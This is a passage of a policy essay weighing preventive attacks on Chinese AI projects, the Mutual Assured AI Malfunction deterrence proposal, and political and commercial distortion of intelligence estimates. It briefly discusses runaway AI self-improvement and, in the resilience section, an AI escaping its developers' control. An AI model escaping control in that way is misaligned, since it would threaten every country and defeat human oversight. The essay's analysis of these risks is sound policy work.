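A military attack on Chinese data centers could be far worse than 10 on this scale, because both countries have nuclear weapons. The next table assumes that a nuclear war would be as bad as a missed warning, at 990, and adds the risk of war to the original C of 10.

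| Chance that acting on a false alarm starts a nuclear war | C | Probability of a real threat needed to justify acting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1% |
| 0.5% | 15 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 20 | 2% |
| 10% | 109 | 10% |
| 50% | 505 | 34% |

A 1-in-200 risk of nuclear war is enough to outweigh the case for acting on the intercepted message. With a 10 percent risk, the message would have to be about 22 times as likely to appear if the threat were real as if it were not, instead of three times, to justify acting.

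Even these thresholds are too low, because the simple formula assumes that attacking a real program always works and does no harm. An attack could start a war whether or not the threat was real, and the rival could rebuild. If an attack does harm C either way and succeeds with probability s, the threshold becomes C / (s × L). With C at 109 and an even chance of success, the threshold is 22 percent.

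The feared loss may also be less than total. CNAS argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate its rivals, since it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI would have limited power to make a country dominant as long as other countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives reasons to doubt that even an early superintelligence could disable a rival's arsenal before the rival noticed. The legal research group LawAI concludes that whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence matters more than who builds it first.

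Nuclear weapons therefore raise the threshold in two ways, by making an attack more dangerous and a missed warning less dangerous. If they cut L to a fifth of its former value, a 10 percent risk of nuclear war would put the threshold at about 36 percent, even in the simple formula.

Superintelligence might eventually defeat nuclear deterrence, as supporters of preventive action fear. But a preventive attack has to come before the rival builds superintelligence, while the rival's nuclear weapons still work. Officials who call defeat by AI an unlimited loss have to measure the loss from nuclear war on the same scale and estimate how likely each is.

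### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to turn these fears into a system of deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that any country making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and thought it already described relations between AI powers.

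MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate, but MAIM relies on acting first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The threat of sabotage can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible, since a country that expects sabotage has less reason to start a program.

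Their clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research entirely on its own. A country that saw a rival approach this point would begin with minor interference, such as secretly sabotaging a training run, and go further only if the rival continued. Missile strikes on data centers would be among the last steps. Meanwhile, the two governments would discuss where the red lines were, build data centers away from cities, and develop ways to inspect each other's work.

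Starting small reduces the harm from a false alarm, which is the scheme's main attraction, but it also lowers the threshold for acting. If the harm from spoiling a training run is only 1 on the earlier scale, officials should do it whenever the chance of a real threat exceeds 0.1 percent. They would then sabotage harmless projects nearly all the time, and the victims might not consider the harm minor.

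Critics at RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a country that gives up its AI program loses much the same thing as a country whose program is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping the race. If countries threatened to sabotage only projects that used the riskiest methods, developers would have a reason to choose safer ones.

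### Seeing the red line

MAIM requires each country to know roughly how far the other has got. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither can know this reliably. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might watch the chips closely and miss a new algorithm that made the chips far more productive.

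Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to report it, and that agencies would have to watch many laboratories at once. Spying could provoke a crisis, because the information that shows how close a rival is to superintelligence would also help a country get there first. Each government might then conclude that the other was about to attack, and decide to strike first. Mazarr, Mueller and Rehman call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

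Nuclear deterrence faces less of this difficulty, because everyone would know that a nuclear attack had happened. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* gives this clear red line as one of the reasons nuclear deterrence works. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says that AI deterrence requires some level of AI progress that outsiders can both detect and stop in time.

Hendrycks and Khoja have replied to these objections in a magazine that Hendrycks edits and that also published Arnold's essay. They agree that poor visibility could lead to war, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that governments will spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks anyway, so governments are safer if they discuss red lines and gradually add inspections.

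This is partly right. MAIM did not create the uncertainty, and agreed inspections would reduce it. But a government that has publicly promised sabotage is under more pressure to act on a doubtful estimate than one that has made no such promise. Until inspections exist, MAIM would add this pressure without giving governments the information they need to handle it.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. But the time that matters is what remains once analysts are reasonably sure a recursion is under way. An observer comparing a rival's released models might need a year to confirm that the rival's progress had doubled in speed. If the recursion took eighteen months, two-thirds of it would be over by then.

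They also argue that a red line needn't be exact. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested the threshold. The comparison supports leaving the line vague, but it doesn't extend to detection. Millions of people would notice a power cut, while people outside a company might not notice that AI had taken over its research. Even METR and Anthropic, with internal data, disagreed about whether Anthropic's progress had already doubled in speed.

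### Rehearsing an intervention

In August 2026 CNAS recommended that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report and served on the national security staff under President Obama, considered options including physical infiltration, cyberattacks and bombing data centers with conventional weapons (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Developpez.com, a French technology site, quotes the report's warning that military strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

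Stokes went further at an online event in early September, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, the *South China Morning Post* reported. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told the newspaper that striking data centers because of how China might someday use them would be "the height of recklessness".

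A good argument for setting the standard of evidence before a crisis is that frightened officials might accept whatever evidence they had during one. If they had already decided that an attack would require, say, reports from two independent human sources and a confirmed change in how a laboratory used its chips, analysts could tell them plainly when the standard had not been met.

The exercise would be much less useful if the players knew that the threat was real. CNAS assumed in its analysis that AGI is imminent or already exists, which is reasonable for studying the consequences but would give players little practice in judging the evidence. In the earlier calculation, 98 of every 100 alarms that justified action were false. Players should therefore face some scenarios in which China is not close to AGI, without being told which ones. CNAS warns that the stages before and after AGI may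 blur together if AGI's arrival is neither sudden nor observable.

Chinese analysts will also draw conclusions from the planning. China.com (中华网), a Chinese news site, covered the proposal under a headline containing the words "utterly reckless". The recommendation came from a private institute, but an analyst in Beijing judging American intentions might reasonably raise their estimate of the probability of an attack. China could respond by hiding its data centers, which would make American estimates less accurate.

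### Why a low estimate may be wrong

The case for fearing a missed warning rests on how hard an AGI program could be to detect, as well as on the worst case. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall points out that nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and leave traces of radiation, whereas AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of places already have. Western agencies missed most of the Soviet biological weapons program for similar reasons, so analysts should take little reassurance from a search that finds nothing.

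A very low estimate also depends on the reasoning behind it. Suppose analysts put the chance of a real threat at 0.5 percent but admit a 10 percent chance that they have made a basic mistake, like the one about Soviet uranium. If they have, they think the true chance is 30 percent. The overall probability is then

(0.9 × 0.5%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 3.45%

When analysts report a very small chance of disaster, nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that they are wrong. An agency with a mixed record should therefore hesitate to report any chance as low as 0.5 percent. Likewise, if officials predict that a rival won't retaliate and put the risk of nuclear war at 1 percent for equally uncertain reasons, that figure is probably too low.

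Governments could also recover from many earlier missed warnings. After the Soviet atomic test surprised the United States in 1949, it still had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union and had years to respond. If AI progress did accelerate out of control, governments might have no time to correct their estimates. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that countries can't base their security on the hope that AI companies are mistaken about automated research.

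This is a strong reason to respond to weak evidence, but not necessarily with force. The Air Force could tolerate its many false radiation alerts because checking them took little effort. At a probability of 1.5 or 3.45 percent, a government could collect more intelligence, question the rival directly and protect its own networks with little risk of starting a war.

### Making a missed warning less costly

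RAND proposes reducing the loss, L. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to be able to withstand a rival's AI advances, whatever course those advances take. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. They don't aim to win the race or slow it down. Mueller also co-wrote RAND's critique of MAIM, so the critique and this alternative come partly from the same person.

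In the simple formula, with C at 10, reducing L from 990 to 660 raises the threshold to about 1.5 percent. Officials who had cut the damage from a missed warning by a third could receive the intercepted message and have no clear reason to act on it. If they cut L to 90, they could wait until the threat was 10 percent likely. Resilience helps even when the intelligence is wrong, and it doesn't require anyone to see inside a Chinese laboratory.

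In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, another RAND researcher, describes what such a policy might involve. The United States would disperse and protect its data centers, greatly improve cybersecurity, and prepare hospitals, utilities and other services to keep working through an attack. It would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. It would also promise not to attack China's AI projects, in the hope that China would promise the same. Brian Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a resilient country could lose the race to AGI and still do better than the winner.

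Following CNAS's advice to prepare to steal or copy Chinese AGI would also reduce L, since coming second matters less to a country that can catch up quickly. But according to the *South China Morning Post*, Stokes acknowledged in the report that American intelligence had for decades not been organized to steal technology.

Mazarr's confidence in resilience depends on a forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and take years to produce new weapons or industries. A country could then notice that it was falling behind and adapt. With runaway progress, a rival might gain new capabilities faster than anyone could build defenses. Published growth figures fit either outcome, so a government can't safely assume that change will be gradual.

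Resilience would also do less against an AI that had escaped its developers' control, because such a system might threaten every country at once. Hendrycks and Khoja regard the risk of such an escape as a separate reason to stop a recursion, even in a friendly country. Better cybersecurity and emergency planning would help, but nobody knows how much.

The two strategies conflict most directly over hardened data centers. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI systems so that nobody could gain by attacking them. Under MAIM, a country that hardened its projects after repeated warnings would confirm its hostile intentions. An American program meant to make war less likely could therefore look to Chinese analysts like preparation for a bid for dominance, much as American analysts took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as proof that it had weapons. Dispersing the data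 centers would also make them harder to count. Mazarr would offer China transparency and public assurances to offset this, but admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

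## Political and commercial pressure on estimates of AI progress

Before a government sabotaged or bombed a rival's AI program, it would need an estimate that the program was dangerous. Officials who favored an attack would want a high estimate, and opponents would want a low one. AI companies would care too, because their sales, regulation and government contracts depend partly on how close the rival seems.

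A leader can punish analysts for an unwelcome answer (direct pressure). Analysts can guess which answer their leaders want and lean toward it without being told to (anticipation). Officials can leave an honest estimate unchanged but quote only the parts that help them (selective public use). Analysts can also depend on information from people who benefit from a particular conclusion (interested sources). Researchers still disagree about how strongly direct pressure and anticipation shaped the 2002 Iraq estimate. Recent disputes over Iran's nuclear program may include examples of all four.

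### How close Iran was to a bomb in 2025

In March 2025, Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" (Gabbard, 2025, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*). She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. On 17 June, four days after Israel attacked Iran, President Trump said he believed Iran had been "very close" to having a weapon. When a reporter mentioned Gabbard's testimony, he answered, "I don't care what she said."

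How close Iran was to a nuclear weapon depends on what one measures. FactCheck.org's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* (2025) collects estimates from an American general and independent experts.

| What Iran would have | Estimated time, if it decided to go ahead |
|---|---|
| Enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | About 1 week |
| Enough for up to ten bombs | About 3 weeks |
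| A crude nuclear device | Several more months |
| A device that a missile could carry | Several months to more than a year |

The uranium figures were based on inputs. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. According to Fortune (2025), about 42 kilograms of this, if enriched further, could make one bomb, so Iran had enough for nine or ten.

But every period in the table starts from a decision that the agencies judged Iran had not made. American officials had been saying since at least July 2024 that Iran could make enough material for its first bomb in one or two weeks, so by June 2025 that estimate had stood for at least eleven months.

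An official in Gabbard's office told FactCheck.org that her testimony and Trump's remark were "congruent", because a country can be close to a weapon without building one. This is logically correct, but many people who hear "very close" will think a weapon is on its way. Singh, an expert interviewed by PolitiFact, said that both claims could be true but that they gave very different impressions of the urgency.

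On 20 June Trump said that Gabbard was wrong. *Trump disavows spy chief Gabbard's take on Iran's nuclear program* (The Jakarta Post, 2025) reports that on the same day she posted that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months, if they decide to finalize the assembly". She still said that this depended on a decision by Iran, but the word "finalize" suggested that Iran had already started assembling a weapon, which she had denied in March.

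### From "obliterated" to "within two weeks"

Days later the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Trump said the attack had obliterated the program. A leaked Defense Intelligence Agency report estimated that the attack had set Iran back by months, not years. The administration had some reason to doubt the estimate, because the agency had written the report within 24 hours, with low confidence and without coordinating with other agencies, according to Just Security. Vice President JD Vance also defended the word "obliteration" by narrowing it to mean that Iran could no longer enrich its uranium to weapons grade or turn it into a weapon, even if it still had the uranium.

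The administration later removed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, says the reason was apparently the contradiction more than the leak. If so, the removal was direct pressure, and it probably encouraged the remaining analysts to anticipate what the administration wanted.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On 4 March Trump told congressional leaders that without the war Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency had said the day before that the agency had no evidence of Iran building a bomb.

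*Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (Hall and Schneid, 2026) reports that Gabbard's written testimony to the Senate on 18 March also conflicted with Trump's claim. She wrote that the 2025 attack had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. She left this out when she read her statement aloud, saying that time was running short. When asked whether the agencies had judged the nuclear threat imminent, she replied that only the president could determine that. Intelligence estimates normally address how soon a rival could have a bomb, even though the president decides whether to attack.

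The next day, Gabbard told the House in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026) that before the war Iran had been trying to recover from "severe damage" and intended to rebuild its enrichment capability. A country can intend to rebuild without having started, so her statements may be compatible. But people who only heard her speak would have thought the program was more active than her written testimony suggested.

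The White House made claims that were hard to reconcile. It defended the 2025 attack by saying Iran's nuclear program no longer existed, and the 2026 war by saying Iran was two weeks from a bomb.

In July, American officials told *The New York Times* that Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, wanted a nuclear warhead that could fit on a missile. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) says they cautioned that much of the intelligence on his views came from before the war. The judgment does not contradict Gabbard's March 2025 testimony, which concerned his father. The judgment became public on the evening Trump met advisers to discuss escalating the war, but the timing alone doesn't show that anyone distorted it.

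### When leaders bypass the estimate

Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* (2026) argues that US intelligence agencies did their job before the war with Iran and that Trump ignored them. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had told Trump that an attack could quickly break Iran's military and might bring down its government. CIA director John Ratcliffe reportedly called the idea of regime change "farcical".

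Netanyahu was a source with a stake in the outcome, but he did not need to change the agencies' estimate because he could speak to the president directly. AI executives also have access to presidents, and unlike Netanyahu, they can offer inside knowledge of the technology.

The public could also misread an AI estimate as it misread the Iranian one. Suppose analysts report that China could gather enough chips for a record training run within three months if its government ordered companies to pool them. An official could say that China was "three months away", and many people would take this to mean three months from AGI. Experts at least roughly agreed on the steps from enriched uranium to a bomb, but nobody knows what steps would remain between a record training run and runaway self-improvement.

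### Which pressures would be strongest

Direct pressure on estimates may matter less for AI than it did for Iran, because officials who dislike one figure can easily find another. Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed American models, for example, ranged from two to eight months. Publicly quoting the more convenient figure attracts much less attention than firing an agency director, so selective quotation is likely to be common.

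It would be harder to detect analysts anticipating what officials want to hear. An analyst can honestly report a longer or shorter gap between Chinese and American models by changing which American model is used for comparison, as with Kimi K2.6. An analyst who knew which answer the White House preferred might choose the comparison that supported it without realizing why.

Robert Hutchings, who chaired the National Intelligence Council from 2003 to 2005, wrote that his staff knew the difference between honest analysis and "adjusting our message to avoid offending the powers that be". Pielke quotes this in *The Politicization of Intelligence* as a professional standard. That standard is easier to meet when the evidence clearly favors one answer.

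The most serious problem is probably that governments depend on sources with a stake in the estimates, and for AI this problem is partly new. During the missile gap, the Air Force had a financial interest in high estimates, but it was part of the government, and other agencies could study the same radar data and photographs. Today private companies hold the best evidence about unreleased models and how much AI speeds up research. Agencies can test released models and count chips, but they need the companies' help to get much of the other evidence.

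### What companies gain

In *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the news site Transformer describes how companies have used the idea of a race with China since 2017. The table lists some of its examples and a claim from Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026).

| Who | Claim | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2017 | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
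| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | Restricting innovation would put American companies behind Chinese ones | Lighter regulation |
| A website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | A California safety bill would let China take the lead | No compulsory safety testing |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Chinese developers are close, but mainly through loopholes and copying | Tighter limits on its competitors |
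| Nvidia | Controls on chip exports are "misguided" | More sales to China |

Altman told American intelligence officials that a foreign country had a secret program, and his company asked for money to match it. The officials had good reason to check the claim, and one concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Nvidia has the opposite interest. It benefits if officials believe that its chip exports do little to help Chinese AI, or that the benefits to America justify any help they give. Nvidia argues that the United States wins by sharing its technology with the world. Other companies have also lobbied against controls. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that leading AI firms told Washington that limits on exports and investment reduce the revenue they need to stay at the frontier.

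Companies can also mislead by saying too little. JPMorganChase points out that neither governments nor companies have much incentive to reveal their progress or their difficulties. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment because the evidence could help competitors. That is plausible, but a company in that position might also want to avoid new regulation, and outsiders can't tell how much either motive matters.

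People with relevant expertise often move between companies and government. Transformer names Tarun Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, among those who helped establish the Biden administration's chip controls. President Trump's AI advisers have included a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz and a former managing director of Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon. An agency that refused to consult anyone with such ties would lose many of the people who understand the subject. Chhabra's estimate of the American lead is close to most independent ones, so a commercial interest doesn't always distort an estimate.

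### How the race reached Washington

According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race took hold in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon cited China to argue against regulation, and defense companies cited it to ask for military spending. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

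A government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned in 2021 that the United States was unprepared and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Some people involved in the commission later worked on the Biden administration's export controls of October 2022. After ChatGPT appeared that November, officials increasingly accepted that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it could gain lasting dominance.

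In January 2025 Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". That same month he gave his unsupported figure for DeepSeek's chips. The figure could still be right, but an analyst would need a reason beyond Wang's word to believe it.

The Trump administration kept the idea of a race but drew different conclusions. Biden's officials had used it to justify keeping chips from China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that America would win if the world ran on American technology, and he thought it better for Chinese AI to use American chips than for China to develop its own. Officials could support either policy by saying America was in a race, without estimating how far behind China was.

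Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and also paid for work at two of the research organizations that Transformer says influenced Biden's policy. Since the article criticizes ideas that these groups promoted, its funding is not an obvious reason to distrust it.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. It proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and priority access to scarce supplies for the project. All twelve members approved the report, but it contained 32 recommendations, so the vote doesn't show how convincing each member found the case for the AGI program.

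One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day in the newsletter Obsolete, found no evidence for this in the commission's report. The commission mentioned AGI only a handful of times in 793 pages, always when recommending that the United States race to build it. It did describe China's wish to lead the world in AI, but a country can want a large AI industry without trying to build AGI.

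Obsolete also lists technical mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI, which is a company, a model. In a single sentence, it defined AGI both as AI at least as good as humans in every kind of thinking and as AI better than the best humans at every task. Congress could not have told from this definition what it was supposed to fund. These errors suggest that nobody with technical knowledge checked the text carefully, though they don't prove the commission wrong about China.

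The commission may have had evidence it could not publish. It received classified briefings and could put what it learned in a secret annex. But its examples of briefing topics do not include AGI, and a commissioner who later defended the proposal did not appeal to secret evidence.

That commissioner, Michael Kuiken, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that Americans should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and should not rely on intelligence agencies to warn them. DeepSeek had released R1 two months after the commission's report, which made his advice look wise and gives good reason to prepare for surprises.

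That advice is a poor reason to believe that China had decided to race, because someone who always expects a surprise would give it whatever the evidence about China. Helberg's claim was about what China was trying to build, and DeepSeek had shown only what a Chinese company could build. People had also confused Iran's capabilities with its intentions.

### When an interested source is right

Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere and have legitimate concerns. A company can also profit from a true warning, so an analyst should ask how likely the company would be to give the same warning if it were false.

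Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company has nearly caught up with the American frontier, and they then listen to American companies that have private information. The next table uses invented figures to show how much different responses from those companies should change the analysts' estimate.

| What the analysts hear | Chance of this if China has nearly caught up | Chance of this if it hasn't | Resulting probability that it has |
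|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from a company with nothing to gain | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| A warning from a company that wants government support | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| No warning from the company that wants support | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| A warning from a chip seller that would lose sales as a result | 30% | 2% | 79% |

A company that wants support would probably give a warning whether or not it was justified, so its warning is weak evidence and its silence is more informative. A chip seller rarely gives a warning, but when it does, analysts should take it very seriously.

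The same warning from three companies that wanted support would raise the probability to 46 percent if each relied on separate evidence, but would leave it at 27 percent if all three were repeating one rumor.

A person's past views can matter in the same way as a financial interest. Obsolete reprints a comment about Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science and technology. After meeting investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024, Hsu reported finding no interest there in an AI arms race. His report carried more weight than it would have from someone who had always dismissed Chinese technology. However, it described only the people he had met, and several Chinese companies were openly pursuing AGI by 2026.

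### Pressure to play a rival down

Leaders who have declared a policy successful have a reason to ignore signs that it is failing. After Trump said that Iran's nuclear program was obliterated, any official who reported that much of it survived would be contradicting him. An official who had promised that chip controls would hold China back would have a similar reason to ignore a strong Chinese model.

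Supporters of chip export controls have to argue both that China is close enough to justify tighter rules and that it is far enough behind to show that the existing ones work. Anthropic says Chinese models are months behind, but cites a forecast that Huawei's chips will provide 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It argues that closing the loopholes could extend the American lead to between 12 and 24 months. These claims are consistent, but an analyst who accepted them all might be slow to notice if Chinese developers found a way to use far fewer chips.

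People who want to sell more chips have a different reason to say AGI is remote, because exporting chips to China then looks less dangerous. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". That view fits the administration's preference for exporting American technology, though Krishnan may hold it for other reasons. If a White House had adopted this view, analysts might hesitate to report that a Chinese company's research was speeding up.

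Chinese sources may also have reasons to misstate the effect of US export controls on chips. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials and state media call the controls futile because they want Washington to drop them. It gives more weight to Chinese executives who say that the shortage of chips is holding them back. But executives might exaggerate the shortage to get more help from Beijing or to excuse a disappointing model.

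A diplomatic opening can create similar pressure. In a 2026 memorandum of understanding with the United States, Iran promised not to develop nuclear weapons. According to *When Warning Loses to Permission*, intelligence had raised doubts about Iran's intentions, but Trump wanted a way out of the war and set those doubts aside.

Transformer cites a report that the United States and China were considering official talks on AI. If such talks produced an agreement to limit automated AI research, and an analyst then found signs that a Chinese laboratory was breaking it, reporting those signs could wreck the agreement and embarrass the officials who negotiated it. The signs would probably be ambiguous, such as a change in how a data center used its chips, so officials who wanted to keep the agreement could easily find an innocent explanation.

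## What corrected past estimates and whether it would work for AI

Corona satellite photographs led American agencies to correct their missile estimate in September 1961, three years and nine months after they first wrote of 500 Soviet missiles. British analysts had come closer to the truth with much the same raw intelligence. The Americans could therefore have reduced their error by seeing more of the Soviet Union or by reasoning better about the evidence they already had.

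Other corrections were slow too. The agencies took about three years to abandon their bomber forecast. Searchers in Iraq reported a year after the 2002 estimate that they had found no weapons, and their search was possible only because the United States had invaded.

Runaway AI self-improvement might leave much less time to correct an estimate. If r were 1.5 and the first doubling took four months, all later doublings would occur within 14 months of the start. Even without runaway progress, effective computing power that grew twelvefold a year would increase about 11,000-fold in the time it took to correct the missile estimate.

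### What outsiders can see

The next table lists signs of a rival's AI progress. The times are rough.

| Sign | Visible from outside? | What it would reveal about runaway self-improvement | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Yes | How much AI research a rival has room to run, but not whether it runs any | A year or more ahead, during construction |
| Power use | Partly | Whether the chips are busy, but not with what | Days to weeks |
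| Chip purchases | Mostly | Roughly how much computing power a rival could have, leaving out smuggled and rented chips | Months ahead |
| Hiring | Partly | What a company is working on. A hiring freeze could mean that AI has replaced engineers or that money is short | Months |
| Published papers | Yes | New methods, if the company shares them | Months after the discovery |
| Released models | Yes | How capable a rival's models were when it finished them | About a week to test one, but perhaps a year to confirm that progress has doubled in speed |
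| Algorithmic advances | No | Whether further gains are getting harder to find | Only through spies, staff or later papers |
| Unreleased models | No | The current pace of progress | Only with inside access |
| Share of research that AI does | No | How close the company is to a self-sustaining loop | Only with inside access, and even insiders disagree |

The visible signs mostly show what a rival could do, and none of them measures r. If experiments limit AI research, a rival with few chips can't accelerate for long, and a complete count of data centers would be nearly as useful as Corona's search for launch sites. But the count would offer little reassurance if better algorithms can make up for scarce experiments.

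Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much as chips. Outsiders learn about these advances mainly when developers publish them. American analysts are fortunate that leading Chinese companies release so many open models, but a company that thought it was close to a decisive lead would have good reason to stop releasing them.

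Papers can also cause false alarms. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that a real breakthrough is hard to tell from an error when scientists first report it, and that many supposed breakthroughs turn out to be hype. An agency that reacted to every claim of self-improving AI would soon lose its readers' trust.

Arnold expects a rival might spread false information to seem less advanced and avoid sabotage. Khrushchev did the opposite when he boasted of missiles he didn't have. Analysts therefore can't correct for deception by always assuming a rival is more advanced than it claims, or always assuming it is less advanced.

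Several weak signs may tell analysts more together than separately. If a company's data centers stay busy while it sharply limits how much customers can use its models, it may have moved chips to its own research, or it may have too few chips to meet demand. This evidence would justify a closer look but little more.

Inside access would reveal far more, but METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic even with the company's help. Access also works only if analysts accept the results. American agencies kept their estimate that Iraq had weapons even after inspectors there found none.

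### The rules adopted after Iraq

In 2004 Congress passed a law to reform the intelligence agencies, partly because of the Iraq estimate. The rules that followed apply to every agency, and four of their requirements address mistakes from the earlier cases.

| What analysts must do | What the earlier cases suggest |
|---|---|
| State how likely a judgment is and how confident they are | This helps little by itself, since the 2002 estimate already gave confidence levels |
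| Describe the quality of their sources | Readers would have learned that the mobile weapons plants depended mainly on one man whom no American agency had checked |
| Consider other explanations | Someone might have written a paper on whether Saddam had destroyed his weapons |
| Tell readers about important disagreements | The August 1960 missile estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, but most agencies still forecast too many launchers |

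Describing sources may be the most useful of these corrections for AI, because much of the evidence comes from companies. Analysts who rely on an American developer's account of Chinese progress could state what the developer stands to gain.

### Testing a structured technique

The 2004 law also required agencies to use structured techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to counter bias. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed. An analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

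The method gives no weight to evidence in favor of an explanation. Suppose one explanation fits nine clues very well but conflicts strongly with a tenth, while a vaguer one fits none of the clues especially well and conflicts mildly with one. The method ranks the vaguer explanation higher.

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. The analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. They had 12 clues, such as the languages he spoke, and knew how common each trait was in each tribe. The researchers could calculate the right answer from the same information.

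The four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent. Their total averaged 154 percent among analysts who worked as they liked and 177 percent among those who used the method. The typical error in each probability was 21 percentage points without the method and 26 with it, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. Analysts who used the method were much better at recognizing which clues were useful, but their answers were no more accurate.

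Simple arithmetic helped more. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's figures to add up to 100 percent, the average error fell by 35 percent. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent.

Karvetski and Mandel later tested the method on 227 people, using evidence from sources of varying reliability, as in real intelligence work. Again, the people who used it were no more consistent than those who didn't.

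Both experiments gave participants the full list of possible answers. Analysts assessing Iraq never seriously considered the right answer, and neither experiment shows whether a structured technique would have led them to add it. Agencies still have a reason to require a list of alternatives, but there is no good evidence that filling in the grid improves their probability estimates.

### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

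*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, such as 9 in 10. Experts from outside the analysts' unit then checked what had happened.

In 94 percent of their forecasts, the analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50 percent. But they were too cautious, especially on hard or important questions, so events they called 75 percent likely happened more often than that. On average, their probabilities differed from how often the events happened by about 13 percentage points. Moving the forecasts further from 50 percent, for example by replacing 75 percent with 90 and 25 with 10, cut this gap to less than 5 points.

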